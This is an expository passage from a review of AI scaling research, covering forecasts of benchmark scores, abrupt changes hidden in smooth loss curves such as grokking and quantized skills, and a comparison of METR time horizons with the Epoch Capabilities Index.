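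A loss of 2.2 has no meaning outside Du and colleagues' experiment, because loss is an average per token and depends on how the tokenizer divides the text and how predictable that text is. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared text, with a correction for vocabulary size, but the comparison then depends on which text is used. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. When loss was measured on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models did, but the order was reversed when loss was measured on computer code.

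*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that, when models are trained on the same text, loss corresponds to capability even if their architectures and tokenizers differ. A loss threshold can therefore be informative about models trained on the same data, but it does not carry over to models trained on different data.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide scores that are moving in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on MMLU. They identified by hand the amount of training compute at which accuracy starts to rise sharply, then sorted the questions into ten groups by how well models below that point had answered them. They scored answers with a version of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability and ignores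 how the rest is split among the wrong options.

On the hardest questions, scores first fell as computation grew and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell, and then rose again and kept rising. The two trends roughly cancelled out below the take-off point, and the average score began to climb at about the point where scores on the easy questions stopped falling. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

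Wu and Lo suggest that the dip on hard questions comes from a distractor, a simpler task that models learn first and that leads to the wrong answer. One of their examples asks which way heat does not flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The right option is "cold to hot without external energy", but models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 operations gave it an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question asked which way heat does flow. However, they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", which overlooking the negation does not explain.

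If the average stays at the guessing level, any group of questions above that level must be balanced by another group below it, whatever the cause. This cancellation therefore doesn't explain why the trends on easy questions turn upwards together.

The sorting may also have produced some of the pattern, because Wu and Lo sorted the questions by the scores of the same small models whose trends they then plotted. If models guess more confidently but no more accurately as they grow, and favour the same letters, then questions where the favoured letter is right would fall into the easy group and the others into the hard group. The two groups' scores would then diverge without any learning. In the paper's example of an easy question, the small models' probabilities fall steadily across the options, from 0.44 for A, the right answer, to 0.09 for D. The right answer to the thermodynamics question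 is D. Two questions are weak evidence for this explanation, but shuffling the options would be a simple way to test it.

Wu and Lo also tried to forecast the rise. Using only models below the take-off point, they fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted a rise that a standard S-shaped fit missed. But they chose the type of each curve after seeing the shape of the data, and they located the take-off point using the full data, which a real forecaster would not have.

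### Forecasting exam scores in 2026

Developers often need a forecast to choose between options, such as which text to train on. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. They measured how often the small models' results correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models was right for about 80% of pairs. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did better with the same amount of computation.

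On five of the ten tests, the plain probability that small models gave the right answer predicted the large models' accuracy better than the small models' own accuracy did. So did the total probability they gave all the options, right and wrong. Metrics that penalise probability on wrong options did not predict better than accuracy. For models close to the target size, accuracy tended to be the better predictor. This fits the account of Schaeffer and colleagues if wrong options mostly add noise to the scores of small models but help determine the scores of large ones.

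A ranking can get a high percentage of pairs right and still lead to a bad decision. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), which audits the same data, describes a ranking that puts the worst collection first. That ranking could get 92% of the 300 pairs right, but a developer who trusted it would lose 7.6 points of accuracy. None of the smaller model sizes ranked more than 89% of pairs correctly.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get more information from each question. They have a model read a solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and record how well it predicts each token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict some steps of the solution. They combine ten statistics, such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five predictions, with eight ways of weighting the tokens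 to get 80 proxy metrics.

On the DataDecide collections, the best of these metrics ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly using about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's computation. Ranking by test accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much computation to do equally well. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the best of the 80 metrics was chosen after the results were known. A separate experiment avoided this problem by testing on benchmarks not used in the selection. In that experiment, a combination of the metrics ranked 18 reasoning models with an average Spearman correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

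They also forecast the final scores of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using checkpoints from roughly the first eighteenth of its training. The table gives the error in percentage points for four of the ten tests and the average error over all ten.

| Test | Forecast from proxy metric | From loss | From computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
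| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metric was best on five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues call it comparable on the others, but that overstates how well it did on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. All the forecasts are for a single training run, so they do not show that the method can predict a larger model's score from smaller models.

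*Hinted Scaling Laws* attempted that harder forecast, on tests that mostly require a written answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one curve to scores at every level of help and used it to predict scores without help. From models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low. Over several model families and three tests, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for ordinary fits.

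*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, on the grounds that averaging the losses discards useful information. The network's mean error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves fitted to loss.

Such forecasts can also go out of date as training methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best accuracy models reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. Estimates from earlier models fit later ones well on four of six tests, but in mathematical reasoning, the best score at a given amount of computation kept rising.

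## Single training runs, where smooth averages contain abrupt changes

A smooth metric can also mislead by averaging away abrupt changes. Pretraining loss is a likely example because it averages over every kind of token. If a model suddenly learned to close brackets, its loss on closing brackets would drop, but the overall curve would hardly move because they are a small share of text. Someone who calls training continuous may therefore mean the average loss, individual skills, or the mechanism inside the network, and a run can be continuous in one of these but abrupt in another.

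### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth power law for loss consists entirely of small drops. On their account, a model learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. It either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first. The frequencies follow a power law:

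p_k ∝ k^−(1+α),

where p_k is the share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill. Suppose that every prediction needs exactly one skill, and that its loss is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. After n skills,

loss = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + constant × n^−α.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss is also a power law in model size, with the same exponent.

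An example with α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0 shows how the steps disappear. The skill frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These add up to about 1.645, so the most common skill accounts for 1/1.645, or 61%, of predictions.

| Skills learned | Loss | Drop from the latest skill | Drop as a share of the loss before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 | 61% |
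| 2 | 0.240 | 0.152 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.038 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 12% |
| 16 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 6% |

Every skill arrives in a single step, but each step soon becomes small even compared with the loss that remains. The k-th skill removes roughly α/k of that remaining loss. For a family of language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.083, at which the tenth skill would remove less than 1%. The smoothness depends on the skills arriving at different times, just as a gradual exam curve depends on questions having different pass marks.

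They then built a dataset that fits these assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, each of which asks whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contains an odd number of ones. Some subtasks come up far more often than others. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell roughly as a power law.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 tasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task. They also trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining its own skill with one shared by all the tasks. On one task, the loss dropped to about half a bit, levelled off, and dropped again when the network learned the shared skill. Half a bit is the expected loss for a network with only one of the two skills. The right answer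 was 1 unless both skills gave 1, so such a network can determine the answer when its skill gives 0, and has to guess the other half of the time. The loss on even a single task can therefore fall in steps, and the loss on a task with many parts could look smooth.

### Token by token in language models

To look for steps in real text, which was not designed to fit the theory, Michaud and colleagues recorded the Pythia models' loss on about 10 million separate tokens at each model size. The loss fell sharply at one size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suppose this is because these tokens need several skills.

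That explanation may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. The paper concedes that it might be simpler to assume learning is smooth at every scale. The losses also did not form two groups, one for learned tokens and one for unlearned ones, as they would have if each token needed a single skill.

The predicted frequencies are also hard to check. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from the loss curve. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with any α from 0.04 to 0.44 and only weakly supports the prediction.

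Later papers found other problems with the theory. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the groups often do not correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent even though some build on others. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

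This analysis also used only one Pythia model of each size. A sharp drop on one token could therefore be luck, as Michaud and colleagues point out, and averaging over several runs might make it disappear.

### The same model, trained hundreds of times

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* examines this kind of luck. A random seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The researchers trained many models that differed only in their seeds, on four tasks:

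| Task | Test | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sums of length 40, after training on lengths up to 35 | 200 |
| Counting | Sequences of length 60, after training on lengths up to 30 | 250 |
| Question formation | Turning statements into questions when the training examples fit two different rules | 80 |
| MMLU | Exam questions, after partly resetting and retraining an existing model | 80 (20 for some runs of a larger model) |

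At many sizes, the addition models formed two clusters, one that handled longer sums and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) and their average score mostly rose gradually, with a sharper change between two and three layers.

The shape of a curve through such results depends heavily on how one summarises the runs. The next table uses invented numbers, in which successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%.

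| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 8 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The mean climbs steadily, while the most common score jumps between sizes 2 and 4. Researchers who train only one model per size would get a series of 5s and 90s. About 71% of such series would show a single clean jump, but the jump could come at any of the three steps. Results in the real experiments also varied by seed. On counting, one seed gave a sharp jump across model sizes and another gave nearly a straight line, with the same data and training settings.

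Averaging over seeds does not always produce a smooth curve, though. On the question-formation task, the mean score jumped from near zero to about 80% when sentences that favoured the correct grammatical rule reached 10% of one part of the training data. On the counting task, the mean fell and then rose as models became wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, so the dip came from a change in how many runs succeeded.

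The successful cluster can also appear suddenly. Among addition models with eight attention heads (parallel units that look back at earlier tokens) per layer, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. The paper treats this as the minimum capacity for the task, although most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. It is hard to say how abrupt the change was because depth can only increase in whole layers.

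### The loss on the worst token

Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters by dividing one broad group of models, with underlying skill levels around the pass mark, into passes and failures. To check, the researchers used the worst-token loss, averaged over all the answers.

The average loss per token would have been a poor substitute for exact match. A model with a loss of 0.01 on 39 tokens of a 40-token answer and 3.0 on the remaining token has an average loss of only 0.085, but it would get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. With a loss of 0.01 on all 40 tokens, it would succeed 67% of the time.

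This score has no pass threshold. If the loss on every token changes gradually, so does the largest loss, even when a different token becomes the worst. If exact match had merely split one group of runs in two, the runs should have formed a single group under this score. They stayed in two groups on addition, but on counting the failed runs were more spread out and the second cluster was less distinct.

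The check is not quite conclusive, because a smooth rescaling can stretch the middle of a single cluster until it looks like two. But a rescaling cannot create an empty gap, so the fewer runs lie between the clusters, the less of the separation it could explain.

The MMLU experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Pretraining 80 models from scratch would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter model with random values. They then trained the whole model on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, scores clustered near zero and at 25% or above. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better.

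Guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model was not producing a valid option. The clusters therefore mainly separate runs that had relearned the answer format from runs that had not, and are weak evidence of differences in knowledge of law or history. The clusters were still visible when the researchers measured loss on the exam questions, but the distribution of general training loss across 80 runs was a single smooth hump that did not show the split.

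All this evidence comes from small models and from models that were partly reset. It shows that random seeds can produce such clusters, but not how much full pretraining runs of large models differ from one another.

### Grokking

The best-known abrupt change within a training run is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered it in small transformers trained to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 like hours on a clock. The networks saw half of the table during training. They got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps, but had very little success with the other half until about 100,000 steps and were not close to perfect on that half until nearly a million.

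The rise looks sudden partly because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. There it takes up half as much space as the wait before it, whereas on a linear axis the wait would fill the first tenth of the plot and the rise most of the rest. For this example, Power and colleagues also turned off weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, to emphasise how late the improvement could begin.

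Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside the network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add a and b, it combines two rotations. It then favours the answer c for which

cos(w(a + b − c))

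is largest, and this is the case when c is the correct sum. The network does this for five values of w, which the paper calls key frequencies.

Because they knew the mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. Restricted loss is calculated from only the part of the output that uses the key frequencies, so it falls as the mechanism improves. Excluded loss is calculated on the training examples with that part removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the mechanism instead of memory.

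| Epochs (passes through the training data) | What the network does | Loss on new pairs | Measures of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorises the training pairs | High | Restricted loss high, excluded loss falling |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Builds the addition mechanism | Still high | Restricted loss starts to fall, excluded loss rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling, excluded loss levels off |

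The sudden change here appears in the loss as well as in accuracy, so right-or-wrong scoring cannot have caused it. The mechanism behind it developed gradually over thousands of epochs beforehand. This is the reverse of the quantization model, in which separate abrupt changes add up to a smooth loss. So even if we know that one level changes continuously, we know little about whether the others do.

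Restricted and excluded loss depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so they can be calculated only after training. Nanda and colleagues say that they cannot predict when the sudden change will come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

A measure of a mechanism also depends on describing the mechanism in the right terms. Researchers had applied the same kind of frequency analysis to multiplication and found what looked like a dense set of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the structure is sparse when analyzed using waves suited to multiplication.

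Grokking depends on the training setup. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough data, the gap between the losses on training examples and new examples disappeared, although both losses still fell sharply after a delay. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like data. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui produced it in linear regression.

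Language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so a long period of memorisation is a doubtful analogy for their training. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) studies a closer case, in which models were trained on each example only once. They performed poorly on old and new examples alike while gradually developing internal features, then suddenly mastered the task.

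### Splitting a smooth loss curve

Nanda and colleagues already knew which task to study. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for abrupt changes without deciding in advance which skills to look for. They divided the loss by example and then by direction. A direction is a particular combination of changes to the model's parameters, and training moves along many of them at once. For one example and one short stretch of training, the method uses

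change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in it),

plus a correction for curvature. Examples whose loss changes at the same time in the same direction probably depend on the same skill, so the method groups them together.

One experiment used a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves revealed which digit of the answer each token was, but not whether it involved a carry. At most 51% of the tokens in any group did. When the loss was split by direction, 97% of the tokens in one group involved a carry.

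They also looked for "hidden breakthroughs" after step 1,000, where the average loss had flattened out, and found them in 35.5% of the groups from the split loss and none of the groups from the ordinary loss. The paper counts a breakthrough whenever a curve's point of greatest acceleration comes after step 1,000. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the percentage reflects when the largest changes came, not how abrupt they were. The plotted curves are better evidence of abruptness, and some do change suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stays smooth.

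In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the same method found groups with a recognisable grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In some directions, the loss fell for one group while it rose for another, so the two changes would partly cancel out in an average. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, so they have tested it only on small models.

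Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, examined the text a model generates rather than its loss. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on a small collection of Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of its non-words peaked and then fell sharply over the same steps, but the loss curves showed nothing unusual.

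The paper's claim that its statistics are continuous measures that avoid the problem of thresholds is doubtful. It counts a word as correct only if the word occurs in the Shakespeare text, so one wrong letter usually makes the whole word count as wrong. It also mostly uses greedy decoding, under which a small change in probability can replace one letter with another.

One of their main signs of a transition may also have a simpler explanation. They counted the correct words in each window of 21 words, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio started near 1 and settled below 1, while the ratio for incorrect words moved the other way. But if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is

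variance / mean = 21p(1 − p) / 21p = 1 − p.

For incorrect words it is p. A gradual rise in the share of correct words would therefore reverse the two ratios without any sudden reorganisation. The formula does not explain the brief peak in non-words. That peak may be a real transition, but the evidence comes from one small model and one short text.

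## Time horizons and capability indexes, an exponential and a straight line from similar data

Two common charts of AI progress over several years cover many of the same models but have different shapes. One shows the length of task that the best models can complete, which has grown exponentially. The other shows a capability index, a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks, which has risen roughly in straight lines.

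### Timing people and scoring models

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, built the task-length chart from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean of 30 minutes and two hours, for example, is one hour, which is twice the first and half the second. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's estimate instead.

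Each model then attempts every task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. To these results METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x),

where t is the human time for the task, and h and α are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. A model therefore has an even chance on tasks of length h, which is its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, read from the same curve.

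The slope α determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose doubling the length of a task halves a model's odds of success. If the model has even odds on two-hour tasks, its odds are 2 to 1 (67%) on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If all models had the same slope, the two horizons would grow at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends for both.

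A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. (METR had warned in May that its older tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.) The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or a factor of ten a year. According to METR (2026), it had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, a factor of 3.6 a year.

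### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the research group Epoch AI, and Ho and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A single benchmark is informative for only a few years, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. The index joins many benchmarks together by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

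where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark with a large α separates models over a narrow range of capability. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the available scores.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easier one, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%. Since σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is 0.88, Y is 2 units more capable than X. On the harder one, Y scores 12% and model Z scores 50%, so Z is 2 units more capable than Y. Z is therefore 4 units more capable than X, although they have no benchmark in common.

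The scale's unit and zero point are conventions. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version. Epoch AI fits a straight line with a slope of 6 points a year to the best non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025. It fits another line, with a slope of 14 points a year, to the best reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer. The highest score in its data from September 2026 is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

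Both charts use item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Both formulas above subtract a difficulty from an ability and pass the result through σ. METR uses the logarithm of the time humans take as the difficulty, rather than estimating it from the models' results, and this puts ability on a scale that people already understand. Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' results, so it has no such outside scale, but it can include benchmarks that nobody has timed.

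### The same formula in minutes and in points

METR's curve has another form that makes no use of logarithms:

σ(α(log h − log t)) = h^α / (h^α + t^α).

Predicted success rates are the same whether a model is described by its time horizon h or by log h. METR reports h, but log h is the quantity in its formula that corresponds to Epoch AI's capability index C. If C rises in a straight line, e^C rises exponentially, and Epoch AI could publish e^C as its index without changing how well its statistical model fits any of the scores.

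Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues on these grounds that the two charts are nearly the same chart with a rescaled vertical axis. Three models show how closely they can match. The GPT-4 horizon is Nguyen and Fithian's rounded figure, and the other two horizons are the ones Lewis uses.

| Model | Horizon in minutes | Doublings above one minute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 | 2.0 | 126.2 |
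| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 293 | 8.2 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 719 | 9.5 | 155.0 |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the index rose by 3.8 points for each doubling of the time horizon, and from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 it rose by 3.9. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to the horizon doubling every 3.3 months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months.

The match is partly luck. GPT-5 has the same index score as Opus 4.5, but METR puts its horizon at about 137 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.5's. The two horizons come from different versions of METR's set of tasks, which may account for some of the gap. Over several years, the index closely follows the logarithm of the horizon, but it doesn't always do so from one model to the next.

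METR's own data also produce both shapes. Lewis finds that the plain share of METR's tasks that a model solves rises by about six percentage points each time the model's time horizon doubles. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis, each doubling puts roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. An even spread between one second and 29 hours would give six points per doubling. Steady growth in the share of tasks solved then appears as exponential growth in the horizon, measured in minutes. The share cannot exceed 100%, and once a model reaches that limit, only longer tasks can show further progress on either axis.

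### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

If the charts differ only in their vertical axis, one can ask which axis measures the size of an improvement. Lewis tests whether minutes do, using the two Claude models in the table. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426. If capability were proportional to minutes, an update less than three months later would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The comparison would be the same with any other unit or zero point. In doublings, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3, compared with 6.2 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. On the index, the same two steps are 5 and 24 points.

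The figures in this example are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At the low end, the gain over Opus 4.5 would be only 25 minutes. Lewis calculates that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about 40% as large as all earlier progress on the 80% horizon. But he reports the same pattern for the better-measured step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, which more than doubled both horizons.

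The conclusion does not depend on these models. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months gains as much in each 3.6-month period as in all the time before it. If capability is measured in minutes, AI now matches all its earlier progress about three times a year. Lewis finds this absurd, but someone who cares about how much paid work a model could take over might accept it. The example therefore counts more against minutes as a measure of how clever a model is than as a measure of its economic value.

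### What fixes the size of an index point

Lewis does not consider the index a better measure. Its equal intervals come from the assumption that σ is the right curve for converting capability into scores, and other S-shaped curves would give different intervals. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88.1% and 98.2% on one benchmark. The table shows the gain in capability under three possible curves.

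| Assumed curve | First gain | Second gain | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 1/(1 + e^−x) | 2.00 | 2.00 | Steady |
| Normal (the bell curve, accumulated) | 1.18 | 0.92 | Slowing |
| Gumbel, exp(−e^−x) | 1.70 | 1.94 | Speeding up |

The index is less sensitive to the choice of curve than this example, because it combines about 50 benchmarks. A model that scores near the top of one benchmark often scores in the middle of another, where the curves differ least. Lewis expects a different standard curve would change some gaps between neighbouring models but leave the overall trend much the same.

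He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted and stretched. New benchmarks are not a random sample, because their designers choose questions that separate the models available at the time. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at detecting small differences, the scores could look much as they would under steady progress. The fitting procedure can tell these cases apart only because it assumes a common curve. Mokken scaling, a looser method, assumes only that more capable models do better on every item, but it produces only an ordinal scale.

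One possible repair is the Rasch model, a version of item response theory in which every item has the same slope. The logarithm of a model's odds of success is then α(C − D). For two models X and Y on the same item, the difficulty cancels:

log odds of X − log odds of Y = α(C_X − C_Y).

The gap between X and Y is now the same on every question. A gain that doubles a model's odds on a hard question, from 1:1 to 2:1, also doubles them on an easier one, from 2:1 to 4:1. If the slopes differ, as they do in Epoch AI's index, the same gain in C might double the odds on one benchmark and quadruple them on another.

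To use the Rasch model, Epoch AI would need benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, which would be hard to assemble. Even then, the unit would measure the odds of answering questions correctly, which need not be proportional to ability. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test has odds of 3 to 2, and one who gets 4 has odds of 2 to 3. The first pupil's odds are 2.25 times as high, but few people would say that pupil is 2.25 times as good at maths. A Rasch model also wouldn't settle whether to draw a line or an exponential, because both scales have a clear meaning. With a slope of 1, adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and doubling e^C doubles them.

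Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model with a shared slope to METR's results for 26 AI systems, and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved. Their ability estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, after they matched the units. The straight line on METR's logarithmic chart therefore depends little on the exact human times.

The conversion into minutes is less regular. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take about 2. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all twelve measures they tried, their model also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a fit that assumes a straight-line relation. So taking logarithms avoids Lewis's absurd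 conclusion about Opus 4.6, but equal distances on a logarithmic chart of horizons still do not represent equal gains.

### Reasons to keep minutes, and to keep points

Unlike an index, time is a ratio scale with a true zero, so a two-hour task takes up twice as much of a worker's day as a one-hour task. A manager deciding which jobs to hand over can use a horizon of five hours directly, but would have to translate an ECI of 150 first.

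The exponential is also a finding about the models. METR does not use release dates when it fits the horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian call the growth "entirely empirical". Success could have had little to do with how long a task takes humans, as METR found for video-understanding tasks, or the horizon could have grown by the same number of minutes each year. Instead, METR reports that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

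Errors in the human times do not easily change this finding. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling every human time, for example, would raise the whole line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

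Lewis accepts that the growth is real but suggests that it may come from how people work. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task, then models that master steadily harder tasks will have exponentially growing horizons. Studies of human test-takers support this. Their completion times usually vary by multiples, and abler people are faster by a roughly constant factor. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular kind of worker. This explanation makes the exponential less surprising, but it does not refute the finding that models complete exponentially longer tasks.

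Horizons measured in minutes also have limited practical meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and their times come from people new to the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with reports of model performance on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores. The example of GPT-5 shows that this conversion can be off by a factor of two, which is too little to explain differences this large.

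A constant gap would affect the horizon's level but not its growth. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the benchmark trend predict. This seriously challenges treating benchmark minutes as working hours, although it covers only four months. High-reliability horizons are also sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam responds to. In the earlier example, where the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, making a tenth of all tasks impossible would halve the 80% horizon.

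The index's straight-line rise is as much a finding as METR's exponential, because neither fit uses release dates. A point also has a constant meaning in the limited sense that it multiplies the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor throughout the scale. According to Lewis, Epoch AI treats the index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, but allows that it may not be linear in other things people care about. Lewis replies that treating it as linear in capability or impressiveness is a stipulation. The dispute matters little for forecasting the index itself, because a straight line can be a good forecast even if its units don't measure capability. It matters more when Epoch AI takes a steeper line to mean that capabilities have accelerated.

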